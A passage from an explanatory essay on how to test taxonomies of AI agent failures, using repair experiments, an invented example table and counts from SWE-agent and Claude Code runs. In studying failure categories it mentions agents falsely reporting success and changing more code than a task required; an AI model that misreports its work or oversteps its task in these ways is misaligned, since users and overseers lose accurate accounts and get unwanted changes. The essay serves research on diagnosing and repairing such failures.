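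A repair team needs two separate "premature" categories only if the failures in them need different fixes. If a final check for unfinished work helps the theorem solver and the command-line agent equally, one category is enough. If the solver needs a larger output limit and the agent needs a better way to tell when a command has finished, the categories should stay separate despite their similar names.

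### The missing test

We can test a whole taxonomy with the same question, by checking whether failures in one category respond to the same repair better than failures grouped another way. None of the agent studies described so far has made this comparison. AdaMAST defines its three main groups by where the repair should go, but it doesn't test whether, for example, changing the surrounding software fixes failures in the group assigned to that repair more often than failures in the other two.

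Suppose a team has 100 failures labelled "repetition" and two possible repairs. One tells the agent to ask the user when a request is ambiguous. The other makes the tool return specific error messages. The team reruns every failed task with each repair separately, and gets these invented results:

| Group of failures | Fixed by asking the user | Fixed by specific error messages |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 repetition failures | 50 | 50 |
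| The 50 with shorter traces | 25 | 25 |
| The 50 with longer traces | 25 | 25 |
| The 50 with an ambiguous request | 45 | 5 |
| The 50 with an uninformative error | 5 | 45 |

If the team can choose only one repair for each category, it fixes 50 failures when "repetition" is a single category. It still fixes only 50 if it splits the category by trace length, but it fixes 90 if it splits by cause. Annotators might agree perfectly on all three groupings, so kappa would not show that splitting by cause is better.

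In a real test, the competing lists should have the same number of categories, because splitting a category, even at random, can never lower the number of fixes on the same set of failures. The team should choose the repairs using one set of failures and count successes on another. It should also rerun the tasks without repairs, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt anyway. If the people who wrote one list also design all the repairs, the test will probably favour their list.

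The closest existing evidence comes from runs of the coding agent SWE-agent. With no extra feedback, "unclean patch contents" was the main failure 13 times and "ad-hoc validation only" 12 times. With AdaMAST's list, the first fell to zero and the second rose to 14. The same warning seems to have affected the two categories differently, which is some reason to keep them separate. But each run was counted under only one main failure, so removing the first problem may have exposed the second in runs that had both.

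Agents can also improve on a failure that isn't on their list. In one set of 50 Claude Code runs, the agent changed more code than necessary seven times without a list, four times with AdaMAST's list and once with MAST's. Only AdaMAST's list has a category for this mistake. The counts are small, but they are a reason to test repairs for particular failures instead of giving the agent a whole list and measuring its overall score.

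The repair test suits a team that repairs agents, but an auditor's categories could fail it and still be good. "False report of success", for example, may cover a dozen mechanisms with no repair in common. The auditor could instead check whether runs in that category caused users more trouble than other failed runs, perhaps by comparing how often someone later had to undo the agent's work.
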